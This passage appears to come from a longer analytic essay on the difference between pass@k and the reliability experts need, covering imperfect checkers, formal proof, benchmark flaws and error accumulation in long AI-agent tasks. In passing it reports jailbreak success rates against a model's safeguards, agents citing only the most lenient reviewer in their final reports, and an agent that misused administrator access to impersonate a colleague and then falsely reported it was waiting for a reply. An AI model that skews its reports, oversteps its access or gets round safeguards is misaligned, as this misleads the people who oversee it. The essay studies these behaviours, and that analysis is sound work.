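| Wrong answers accepted (b) | p = 30% | p = 5% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89% | 50% | 16% | 2% |
| 1% | 98% | 83% | 49% | 9% |
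| 0.1% | 99.8% | 98% | 91% | 49% |
| 0.01% | 99.98% | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

If successes become ten times rarer, the checker must wrongly accept about a tenth as many answers to stay equally trustworthy. Wrong rejections matter much less. If the first checker accepted every right answer instead of 95%, the share of accepted answers that are right would rise only from 50% to 51% in the 5% column. A checker that rejected half the right answers but accepted only 0.1% of the wrong ones would raise that share to 96%, though it would take 40 attempts to get each accepted success.

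More attempts don't make up for a weak checker. With the 5% system and the first checker, pass@100 is 99%, but a user who takes the first accepted answer gets a correct one only half the time, however many attempts are allowed. A second check with the same error rates raises that share from 50% to 95% if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, but rerunning the same tests doesn't raise it.

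A weak checker can still save an expert's time. If an attempt costs $1 and an expert charges $100 to read an answer, finding one success among 20 unfiltered answers costs about $2,020. If the first checker filters the answers for free, the expert reads two answers per success, and the cost falls to about $221.

### Ten thousand attempts at one problem

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues measured both how often a set of attempts includes a success and how often simple methods identify it. They used models that are now old and weak, and sampled up to 10,000 independent attempts per problem. Their measure, "coverage", is pass@k with a perfect checker.

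| Problems | Model | Fewer attempts | More attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software faults (SWE-bench Lite) | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% with 1 | 56% with 250 |
| Programming contests (CodeContests) | Gemma-2B | 0.02% with 1 | 7.1% with 10,000 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | Pythia-160M | 0.27% with 1 | 57% with 10,000 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 82.9% with 100 | 98.44% with 10,000 |

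The 56% beat the best single-attempt result of the time, 43%. But on the problems in the last row, where no program could check the answers, the largest improvement from any of three selection methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%, while coverage rose by more than 15 points over the same range of attempts.

Even the 56% is more than a user with a new bug could expect, because the benchmark's tests come from the fix that the software's maintainers eventually adopted, and an unfixed bug has no such tests yet.

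Coverage also grew in a way that looks odd at first. At a single problem, the chance that all k independent attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially. Averaged over many problems, though, the shortfall followed a power law, roughly k^(−b) for some constant b, which shrinks far more slowly. (Here b is an exponent, not the checker's error rate, and the shortfall is the negative logarithm of pass@k, which is close to the share of unsolved problems once that share is small.)

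Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain this by the differences between problems. If a system's success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the average share of problems still unsolved after k attempts, the mean of (1 − p)^k, is 1/(k + 1). That leaves 9% unsolved after ten attempts and 1% after a hundred. If every problem had a success rate of 50%, pass@1 would also be 50%, but only 0.1% would remain after ten. When success rates vary, the easy problems are solved quickly and those left have tiny success rates. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the power law appears exactly when the density of problems with success rate p behaves like p^(b − 1) near zero.

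Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed the exponential fall problem by problem, on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful prompts that an attacker tried to get past a model's safeguards. Llama 3 8B did not follow the power law because the attacker eventually succeeded on every prompt, so the very hard prompts that produce the power law were missing. Schaeffer and colleagues also estimated the power law's exponent from the distribution of success rates across problems. On synthetic data, this took 100 to 10,000 times less computing than extending the curve directly. A regulator could use this method to forecast pass@k for a large k, though the forecast would depend on an assumption about how the success rates too low to measure are distributed.

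A problem that a system first solves after about 10,000 attempts probably has a success rate near one in 10,000. A checker that accepts 1% of wrong answers would accept about 100 wrong answers along with the right one. The gains in pass@k at large k thus come from the problems on which a success is hardest to recognise.

### Formal proof

The most reliable checker is a formal proof system such as Lean. It almost never accepts a wrong proof of the statement it is given, so a user can run as many attempts as the budget allows and keep any proof that passes. The ten mathematical results that OpenAI announced for Astra in August 2026 had Lean proofs. According to Quartz (2026), the files contained no "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step.

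About 42% of the main results in the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI has warned that some of the others may contain errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It revised fourteen more. OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the problem, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae credits outside experts.

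Three of the 722 papers had been withdrawn after a day, so the error rate is at least 0.4%, and readers may find more errors. The number of remaining errors depends on how OpenAI chose what to publish. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI released only the results it judged significant. If the model answered all of its roughly 4,000 problems and got 400 right, for example, an informal check that kept every right answer and 2% of the wrong ones would let through 72 errors, about 15% of the published total. If the model left most of the hard problems unanswered, that share would be much smaller.

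Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model did not solve, which would make the share it solves easier to estimate. He expects most of the proofs to be right or repairable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He would treat OpenAI's claim about single prompts to single agents as unverified until others can use the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

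A formal proof can also be correct and still prove something other than what its author announced. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof did not match the argument in the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch probably isn't fatal, but readers can't rely on the Lean check to verify the paper's argument.

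The dispute over Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, is about whether the right statement was proved. In October OpenAI announced a proof that the pure form of the theory exists, and called this part of a Millennium Prize problem. The mathematician Peter Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the problem's official description excludes existence proofs of this kind unless they also establish further properties of the theory. If he is right, Lean accepted a valid proof of a weaker claim than the one OpenAI advertised.

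Formal proof still requires experts, but it changes what they check. According to Woit's follow-up, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the experts who examined the pure Yang–Mills result mainly checked that the Lean version agreed with the claims in ordinary language. This is hard, but easier than verifying a 1,147-page manuscript line by line. It is easier still when people write the formal statement before the attempts begin, because then the system can't choose a weaker one.

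### Automatic tests

Most software has no formal specification, so programmers run it on selected inputs and compare the results with what they expect. These tests sometimes pass incorrect programs and fail correct ones.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 software tasks, which Bjarnason and colleagues used in their study of randomness. OpenAI's model o3 had not solved these 138 tasks consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and at least 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws in the tests or the description. This rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected tasks that a model had struggled with, but the flawed tasks, about 82, already make up 16% of the 500.

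Most of the flaws cause correct solutions to be rejected. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require details that the description never mentions. One task is to change a tool that draws diagrams of code, and its tests fail unless the solution contains a function called `get_annotation`. In another 18.8%, the tests check for extra features, for example when the task describes one fault and the tests cover three. Repeated attempts may eventually guess the expected name, which raises pass@k even though the repair is no better.

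Training data can also give a model the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the model's written reasoning connected with a later release of the software. The tests correctly accepted the solution, but the success was evidence that the model had remembered the parameter.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, but later withdrew the recommendation. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. If so, the best model, which passed 80.3% of the tasks, must have passed broken ones amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. Tests that check too little may explain most of these passes. The engineers who reviewed the tasks named this as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark.

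Tests that check too little distort best-of-many scores the most. If a system never repairs a certain fault but 2% of its attempts pass the tests, a single attempt would rarely mislead anyone. In 100 attempts, however, there is an 87% chance that at least one passes, and pass@100 then records a success that never happened. Brown and colleagues found a small example in a set of school mathematics problems, where the answer key was wrong for one problem. The larger of their two models never gave that wrong answer in 10,000 attempts, while the smaller one sometimes did and was marked correct.

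Tests can also be unstable. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite tasks could give different verdicts on the same solution. In CodeContests, 35 of the 122 problems they could examine had tests that failed solutions listed as correct.

A programmer who writes tests for his own problem can do better than these benchmarks, which use tests written for another purpose. But he needs to understand the job well enough to write the tests.

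### Majority vote

When answers are short enough to compare, a user who has no other way to check them can take the most common one. This favours the answer the system is most likely to give, whether or not it is correct. With only two possible answers, if a system is right 60% of the time, a majority vote over 25 attempts is right 85% of the time. If the system is right only 40% of the time, the same vote is right 15% of the time, and a vote over 101 attempts is right about 2% of the time.

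With more possible answers, the right one only needs to be the most common. A success rate of 30% is enough if the errors scatter over dozens of different answers, but not if 40% of the attempts make the same mistake. Systems often repeat a mistake across attempts, as they did on the clinical questions in the previous section.

Majority voting picks the most common answer, which explains why selection in *Large Language Monkeys* stopped improving after about 100 attempts. If only one attempt in a thousand is right, more attempts make it more likely that at least one is right, but the right answer remains rare and never wins the vote. Voting also has little direct use for proofs and programs, because two correct ones are rarely identical.

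### Judgement by models and experts

A model can read a whole argument, so in principle it can pick out a rare right answer that a vote would miss. In *Large Language Monkeys*, a model trained to score answers did no better than voting, although the solutions contained the information needed to recognise right answers. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions whose answers matched the key and found sound reasoning in 96, even on problems that the answering model rarely solved.

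The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, AI agents that could run the code and inspect the files identified 200 broken tasks, with a researcher making the final judgement, while human engineers identified 249. The engineers' most common verdict on a flagged task was never "not broken". ProofCouncil, the harness that beat a direct query to Astra on the First Proof problems, checks its own work, but it also differed from the direct query in other ways.

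Results are less encouraging for research that has no automatic test. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, one each. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The original authors graded the resulting papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but they dropped promising ideas after small, weak experiments and wrote papers that the reviewers found hard to follow.

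One of the agents' AI reviewers was a separate copy that saw only the finished paper and a review form. It never recommended acceptance in any round of revision. Its criticisms largely agreed with those of the human experts, though it buried the worst faults among minor ones. Kirgis and colleagues point out that this doesn't establish its accuracy, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good. Testing its accuracy would require good papers as well as bad ones.

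One of three outside AI tools was more lenient than the others and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports, although the other reviewers disagreed. An agent that consults several reviewers and relies on the most lenient one is picking the best of several attempts at acceptance. If three reviewers each wrongly accept 10% of bad papers, independently of one another, at least one will accept a given bad paper about 27% of the time.

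Even a perfect reviewer could not have picked out a good paper, because neither agent had produced one. The study is therefore better evidence about the success rate than about selection. Its sample is also small, and the graders, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written the papers. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results.

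Human experts make the final judgment on work of this kind, and they are slow and inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each review took days. They cite an experiment in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Someone who can easily produce weak papers can exploit this inconsistency by submitting many of them. If each has a 10% chance of acceptance, 20 submissions have an 88% chance of at least one success.

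Mathematicians agree more about what counts as a proof, but their time is just as limited. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that the correctness of research-level proofs is hard to establish without expert review. After the October release, the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. When a system writes papers faster than specialists can read them, extra attempts lengthen the queue but hardly increase the number of usable results.

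### Which expert tasks yield to repeated attempts

The same rise in pass@k is therefore worth very different amounts in different jobs.

| Expert task | What identifies a success | What a user gains from many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking a copy of a program | The attack works or it doesn't | Nearly the full pass@k |
| Proving a theorem with a fixed formal statement | A proof system | Nearly the full pass@k |
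| Repairing software | Tests, often incomplete | Much of it, if the tests fit the job |
| Answering a question with a short answer, such as a diagnosis | A vote, or a later examination | Little, unless the right answer is already the commonest |
| Writing a research paper or a contract | Experts who read each version | As much as the experts have time to find |

This division matches agents' results in AI research. Kirgis and colleagues list several evaluations in which agents beat human experts on tasks with an automatic score, such as training small language models more efficiently. Agents failed on their own open-ended questions, which had no such score.

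In the first two rows, many unreliable attempts can add up to a dependable result. With five attempts and a perfect checker, the 30% system returns a right answer 83% of the time and nothing the other 17%. It never returns a wrong answer, which few human experts could promise. With the checker that accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, the same system returns a right answer 76% of the time, a wrong one 9% and nothing 15%. An attacker may not mind the 9% if he can test the result on his own computer first. He can tolerate far fewer wrong acceptances in biology, where each test is slow.

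A task can move up the table as checkers improve. Kirgis and colleagues note that a model that could reliably judge AI research could also provide a training signal and lead to rapid progress. A regulator should therefore date any finding that a system can't turn its peak performance into dependable results, and repeat the test when better checkers become available.

The tester can have the system make its k attempts, have someone pick one using only the checker that real users would have, and grade that one against the answer key. For Llama-3-8B on the mathematics problems, with 10,000 attempts, this would have given a score of about 41% instead of 98%.

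## Whether errors add up over long tasks

A job that takes an expert a week consists of many steps and, as in Kremer's O-ring model, one mistake may spoil the result. If a task has N necessary steps and a system gets each one right with chance p, independently of the others, it completes the task with chance

p^N.

This is the formula for pass^k with steps in place of attempts. A system that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 10-step task 90% of the time. Its chance of finishing falls below half at 69 steps and is 0.004% at 1,000. To complete a 1,000-step task half the time, it would need to get 99.93% of its steps right.

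If real work follows this formula, a system could equal experts on every short task and still fail at nearly all of the experts' longer jobs. A rule that relied on tests of short tasks would then restrict systems too early. But the formula assumes that every step is necessary, that mistakes are independent and that nobody corrects them. People often make mistakes in long jobs and still finish them. An accountant who adds up a column wrongly may notice later, when the totals don't match.

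### Mistakes that an agent repairs

Suppose a system repairs a share r of its mistakes before they do lasting damage. Each step then has a chance (1 − p)(1 − r) of being fatal, and the system completes the task with chance

(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))^N.

The table applies this to a system that gets 99% of its steps right at first.

| Share of mistakes repaired | Number of steps at which success falls below half |
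|---|---|
| None | 69 |
| 50% | 139 |
| 90% | 693 |
| 99% | 6,932 |

Fixing nine out of ten mistakes helps as much as cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1%. Fixing mistakes is often easier, at least in software, where a failing program usually prints an error message and the agent can try again.

AI systems already complete some long tasks, which suggests that they often repair their errors. Claude Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated company network, a task of 32 steps, in three of ten attempts. If each step took 20 commands and every command had to be right, the model would have needed a 99.8% success rate per command to do this. That rate is hard to believe in an unfamiliar network, where many commands are guesses, so most of its wrong commands probably did no lasting harm.

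*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failures of systems in which several AI agents share a task. The earliest mistake that led to the failure typically came 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of all the runs, but no response removed the error.

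One example from the paper shows how a single mistake can persist. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, so it renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A person would probably have checked after a few minutes.

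This evidence is limited because the sample contains only failed runs, so the study can't estimate r. If agents had made serious mistakes in 1,000 runs and repaired them in 900, those 900 runs would have succeeded and been left out of the sample. The annotations also came from a language model, which rated its confidence as high for only 38 runs. The most useful finding may be that returning the agents to an earlier state would have been enough to fix the error in 35 runs, but in 56 the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again.

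Trying to correct errors can also introduce new ones. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites experiments in which asking a model to reconsider its answers made some correct ones wrong. Suppose a system gets 99% of its steps right and then reviews each one. If the review fixes half the mistakes but makes one in a hundred correct steps wrong, the error rate rises from 1% to about 1.5%. The paper also cites a test in which early errors made later ones more likely for models that answer without written reasoning. In the same test, the accuracy of Qwen3 with reasoning switched on stayed fairly stable up to the hundredth turn.

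*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) concludes that the risk per step increases as a task goes on. It measures an average reliability of 61% per step and projects success rates of 42% on 8-step tasks and 24% on 100-step tasks. A single system that was 61% reliable on every step would complete 8 steps only 2% of the time, so the projections presumably average over cases with very different reliabilities. If so, they don't show how fast success declines in any one case.

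### What METR's time horizons measure

METR's time horizon can be measured without counting steps. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, testers estimate how long each task takes a skilled person, run the AI system six times on each task, and fit a curve that relates its success rate to the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. The horizon measures difficulty rather than working time, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. It also reflects agents' ability to fix their own errors, because only the final result counts.

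METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3 hours. The model therefore matches a skilled person on a task that takes two working days if the pass mark is a 50% success rate, but only on a morning's work if the pass mark is 80%.

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In January, METR (2026) reported that its confidence intervals were still very wide and that it had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, estimating the times for the rest. The tasks have clear instructions and automatic grading, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole.

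METR's newer tests address some of these problems. They include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In one test, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. The title of METR's November update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), describes abilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

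A blog post, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real research tasks inside the company grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. If that is right, horizons measured on METR's tasks may overstate how long a job a system can do in an office. METR's cleaner tasks may still be the better guide for a rule based on what a system can do at its best.

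METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. If 1% of the tasks were impossible because of a fault in the test, even a perfect system would only just reach 99%. Anyone who wants the figure has to extrapolate from the 50% and 80% horizons, and the estimate depends on how the risk of failure changes during a task.

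### A constant risk of failure

The hazard rate is the chance of a fatal error in the next stretch of a task, given that none has happened yet. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025) proposed that an agent's hazard rate is roughly constant per minute of human working time. The success rate then halves with every additional stretch of length h, the 50% horizon:

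S = 2^(−t/h),

where t is the time a person needs for the task. Radioactive atoms decay by the same law, so Ord called h the agent's half-life. This is p^N with minutes in place of steps. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

From this law, Ord calculated that the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one-seventieth of the 50% horizon. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord thought was close enough given the noise. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor*, METR reported about 55 and 20 minutes for the same model in March 2026, the month it corrected a mistake in its calculations. The predicted ratio of 0.32 lies between the original 0.25 and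 the later 0.36.

Ord thought the good fit suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. Human results did not fit a constant hazard rate. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Ord wrote that a constant hazard rate predicts 6.25% at 12 hours, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so his formula gives 0.4% and the gap is larger than he stated. He suggested that people might be better at repairing their mistakes, or that the graph might mix people of different abilities.

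### A risk that seems to fall

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible formula to the same data, the Weibull distribution:

S = exp(−(t/s)^k).

Here s sets the scale, and k determines how the hazard rate changes over time. When k = 1, the rate is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. If k is above 1, the risk of failure increases as the task goes on, as with a machine that wears out. If k is below 1, the risk decreases, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second than it was in the first.

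Hamilton found k below 1 for every model. Zhao gives Hamilton's values as between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. In February, Ord withdrew his hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He was convinced because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a formula with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. Newer models had not come closer to the human value of k, but had improved because their hazard rates were lower at every point in the task.

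Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 16 hours. Under the Weibull formula, the ratio of its 99% horizon to its 50% horizon is

(ln 0.99 / ln 0.5)^(1/k) = 0.0145^(1/k).

At k = 1, the 99% horizon is 0.0145 × 960 minutes, or about 14 minutes. At k = 0.6 it is less than one minute. The table gives the other horizons, calculated the same way.

| | k = 1 | k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours |
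| 90% horizon | 2.4 hours | 42 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |
| Success rate on a 40-hour task | 18% | 30% |

Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of about 3 hours is closer to the second column. A lower k makes a system less dependable on short tasks but more likely to complete long ones, which widens the disagreement between the three views of how to score a system. If all 40-hour tasks were equally hard, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be 62% at k = 1 and 83% at k = 0.6. Someone who judges by peak performance should therefore worry more about the system with k = 0.6, while someone who wants a dependable system should prefer the one with k = 1.

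If horizons double every four months, as Newsroom America reports for METR's original chart, the 99% horizon would reach a given length about two years after the 50% horizon if k = 1, and more than three years after it if k = 0.6. A rule that required 99% reliability on day-long tasks would therefore apply years later than one that required 50%. This assumes that horizons at every success rate grow at the same pace, as METR expects.

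The 99% figures are all calculated from curves rather than measured. Ord points out that METR's own curve, the log-logistic, fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. He concludes that horizons at this level are deeply uncertain. With the human value of 0.37 and a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the Weibull formula gives a 99% horizon of about 0.6 seconds, which should not be taken literally.

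The 14-minute estimate is also very sensitive to a system's success rate. Nguyen and Fithian found that human time hardly predicts difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes, so a tiny change in the success rate could move the 99% horizon from one end of that range to the other. They also conclude that a horizon can rise from 3 to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

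### What repeated runs can reveal

Hamilton's curve compares short tasks with long ones, so it does not show that agents fail less as they get further into a task. The average can fall slowly because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

Suppose half the tasks of any length are easy, with a half-life of 100 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. Within each task, the hazard rate (the chance of failing at any moment, given no failure so far) is constant. The system succeeds on 75% of one-hour tasks on average. If every task had the same constant hazard rate, that result would predict 5% success on ten-hour tasks, but the system succeeds on 47%. It appears to become less likely to fail as it goes on because it almost always completes the easy ten-hour tasks and almost never completes the hard ones.

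Zhao proves that this ambiguity is general. Any log-logistic curve with a slope parameter of at most 1 could come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazard rates, or from one in which the hazard rate rises within every task. A Weibull fit of k = 0.6 shows only that k within tasks is at least 0.6. Measuring the same curve more precisely would not resolve the ambiguity.

Repeated runs of the same task add information that the curve lacks. With a constant hazard rate, two successes in a row on a ten-hour task are as likely as one success on a 20-hour task, because both require 20 hours without a fatal error. In the example above, both have a probability of 44%. For other values of k, Zhao shows that

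pass^r at length t = pass@1 at length r^(1/k) × t,

where r is now the number of runs. For two runs, the equivalent single task is 3.2 times as long at k = 0.6, twice as long at k = 1, and 1.4 times as long at k = 2. A tester can measure both curves, see how far apart they are, and calculate k.

Zhao did this with METR's data. No model's results gave clear evidence that k is below 1, though this doesn't rule out a falling hazard rate. In METR's older set of tasks, the results for all five leading models indicated that k is above 1, which means the hazard rate rises. In the newer set, the results for nine of ten leading models indicated the same when he used all the tasks, but none did when he used only the tasks for which METR had timed people.

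These conclusions depend on assumptions that can't be confirmed from the data. The runs must be independent given the difficulty of the task, the mix of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length, and METR's type of curve must be right. Interpreting k as a change in risk during a task also requires assuming that a ten-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that goes on for longer. Otherwise, k above 1 may mean that difficulty for an AI system grows faster than the time people need. Zhao thinks an experiment would have to test the same task at several lengths to distinguish these explanations. AI assistants did much of the derivation and coding for his paper. He checked the results himself, but independent confirmation would be valuable.

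Zhao also reports a simpler result by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría (2026), who used METR's data to estimate the task length at which there is a 50% chance that four runs all succeed. On average, this length was 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon in the older set of tasks and 2.39 times shorter in the newer one. With a constant hazard rate, it would be four times shorter. If k were 0.6 and all tasks of the same length were equally hard, it would be about ten times shorter.

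Dividing a 50% horizon of 16 hours by the factor of 2.3 gives about 7 hours. To have a 50% chance of completing four equally hard seven-hour tasks in a row, a system would need an 84% success rate on each, but Claude Mythos Preview's success rate falls below 80% at about 3 hours. The 7-hour and 3-hour figures are compatible only because runs of the same task tend to end the same way, as they did for GPT-5 on about two-thirds of METR's tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours.

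For work that lasts about a day, requiring four successes in a row is much less strict than requiring 99% reliability on every task. The first requirement would shorten the longest task that counts as expert-level by a factor of about two, and the second by a factor of 70 or more.

### Software and documents

The effect of length also depends on the kind of work. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested 10 open-weight models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. They ran each task three times with each of two scaffolds, for 23,392 attempts in total. Each task has three to six weighted parts, so an attempt that completes only some of them gets partial credit. The table shows the average score out of 1, grouped by how long the task would take a person.

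| Kind of work | Up to 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | 2 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Documents | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The score for software fell by half, while the score for documents hardly changed. Khanal and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of actions each task requires. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, because a program can process hundreds of rows at once, whereas a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. If errors accumulate with each action, the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to the total error.

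They also argue that success falls faster than p^N predicts. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the shortest tasks. If tasks in the third group are about four times as long, it should have completed 33% of them, but it completed 22.2%. Assuming a factor of four favors this argument, however, because those tasks take people 30 to 120 minutes and the shortest take at most five, so they are at least six times as long. The strongest models don't fit the argument either. DeepSeek V3 completed 92.9% of the shortest tasks and 79.8% of the longest, which take people at least 24 times as long. If the hazard rate per minute were constant, it would have completed at most 17% of the longest tasks.

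Long tasks also seem to be harder from the start. GLM-4.5 Air ended 1% of its attempts at the shortest tasks before completing the first part, but 25% of its attempts at the longest. Khanal and colleagues interpret this as a sign that one mistake leads to another. An equally plausible explanation is that the first part of a long task is harder, in which case these attempts failed before errors could accumulate.

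A test of short tasks can mislead a regulator. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on the shortest tasks, 94.9%, but fell to 66.7% on the longest, where MiniMax M2.5 reached 82.8%. A regulator who based a threshold on short tasks would rank GLM-4.5 Air first, although MiniMax M2.5 is more capable on the longer tasks that resemble an expert's work.

Two other results bear on whether agents can recover. Khanal and colleagues found that agents "melted down" in up to 19% of attempts, meaning that their tool calls suddenly became more disordered. The strongest models did this most often, because they tried more ambitious strategies. The second scaffold gave each agent a notepad for important observations, which should have helped it keep track of a long task. It didn't improve any of the ten models' scores on long tasks, and it lowered some.

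The experiment has limits that make long tasks look harder than they are. Each attempt was limited to a maximum number of steps and 120,000 input tokens, so some failures on long tasks may have happened because the model ran out of steps or tokens. By comparison, AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on its network. The models were also weaker than the leading ones of late 2026. The most useful result is the difference between software and documents, since both kinds of work had the same limits. It means a regulator can't use one rate of decay to predict performance on long jobs from performance on short ones.

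Microsoft researchers also found that performance declined over long chains of delegated work, but they warn against applying this result directly to products. *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* points out that companies often add checks, memory and human supervision to a model. A test of the model alone may therefore underestimate what the complete product can do over a long task.

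### A million steps without a mistake

The most striking case against the simple argument is *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025), which describes a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. A system that got 99.99% of its moves right would finish without a mistake about once in 10^45 runs.

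Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a fresh copy of a model, which received only the current position and the information needed for that move. Several copies answered the same question, and the system accepted an answer when it was a set number of votes ahead of the others. It also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these are signs that a model's reasoning has gone wrong.

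The mathematics of the vote explains why this works. Suppose each answer is right with chance p, the answers are independent, and all the wrong ones agree with each other, which is the worst case. If the system requires a lead of m votes, it picks the right answer with chance

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^m).

If each answer is right 99% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes gives about one wrong choice per million moves, and the system would solve the whole puzzle without error 34% of the time. A lead of four gives about one wrong choice per hundred million moves, which raises that chance to 99%, and takes about four answers per move on average. A task a thousand times as long would need a lead of only one or two more votes, so the number of answers per step grows very slowly with task length.

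This result depends on the puzzle. Its million moves follow a known strategy, which the researchers included in the instructions. The right move depends only on the current position, so a model doesn't have to remember earlier moves, and answers are short enough for software to check whether they match exactly. Even before the vote, the model also got nearly every move right. If most of the answers at a step had shared a mistake, the vote would have chosen it.

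Few expert jobs meet these conditions. METR deliberately leaves out tasks that are easy to split into independent pieces, so it counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The puzzle's moves depend on each other, but each is tiny, and the puzzle is hard only because it has so many of them. METR describes a typical long task as debugging a complex system where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only in light of earlier ones. Nobody can write down the steps of such a task in advance or give each one to a worker who knows nothing about the rest.

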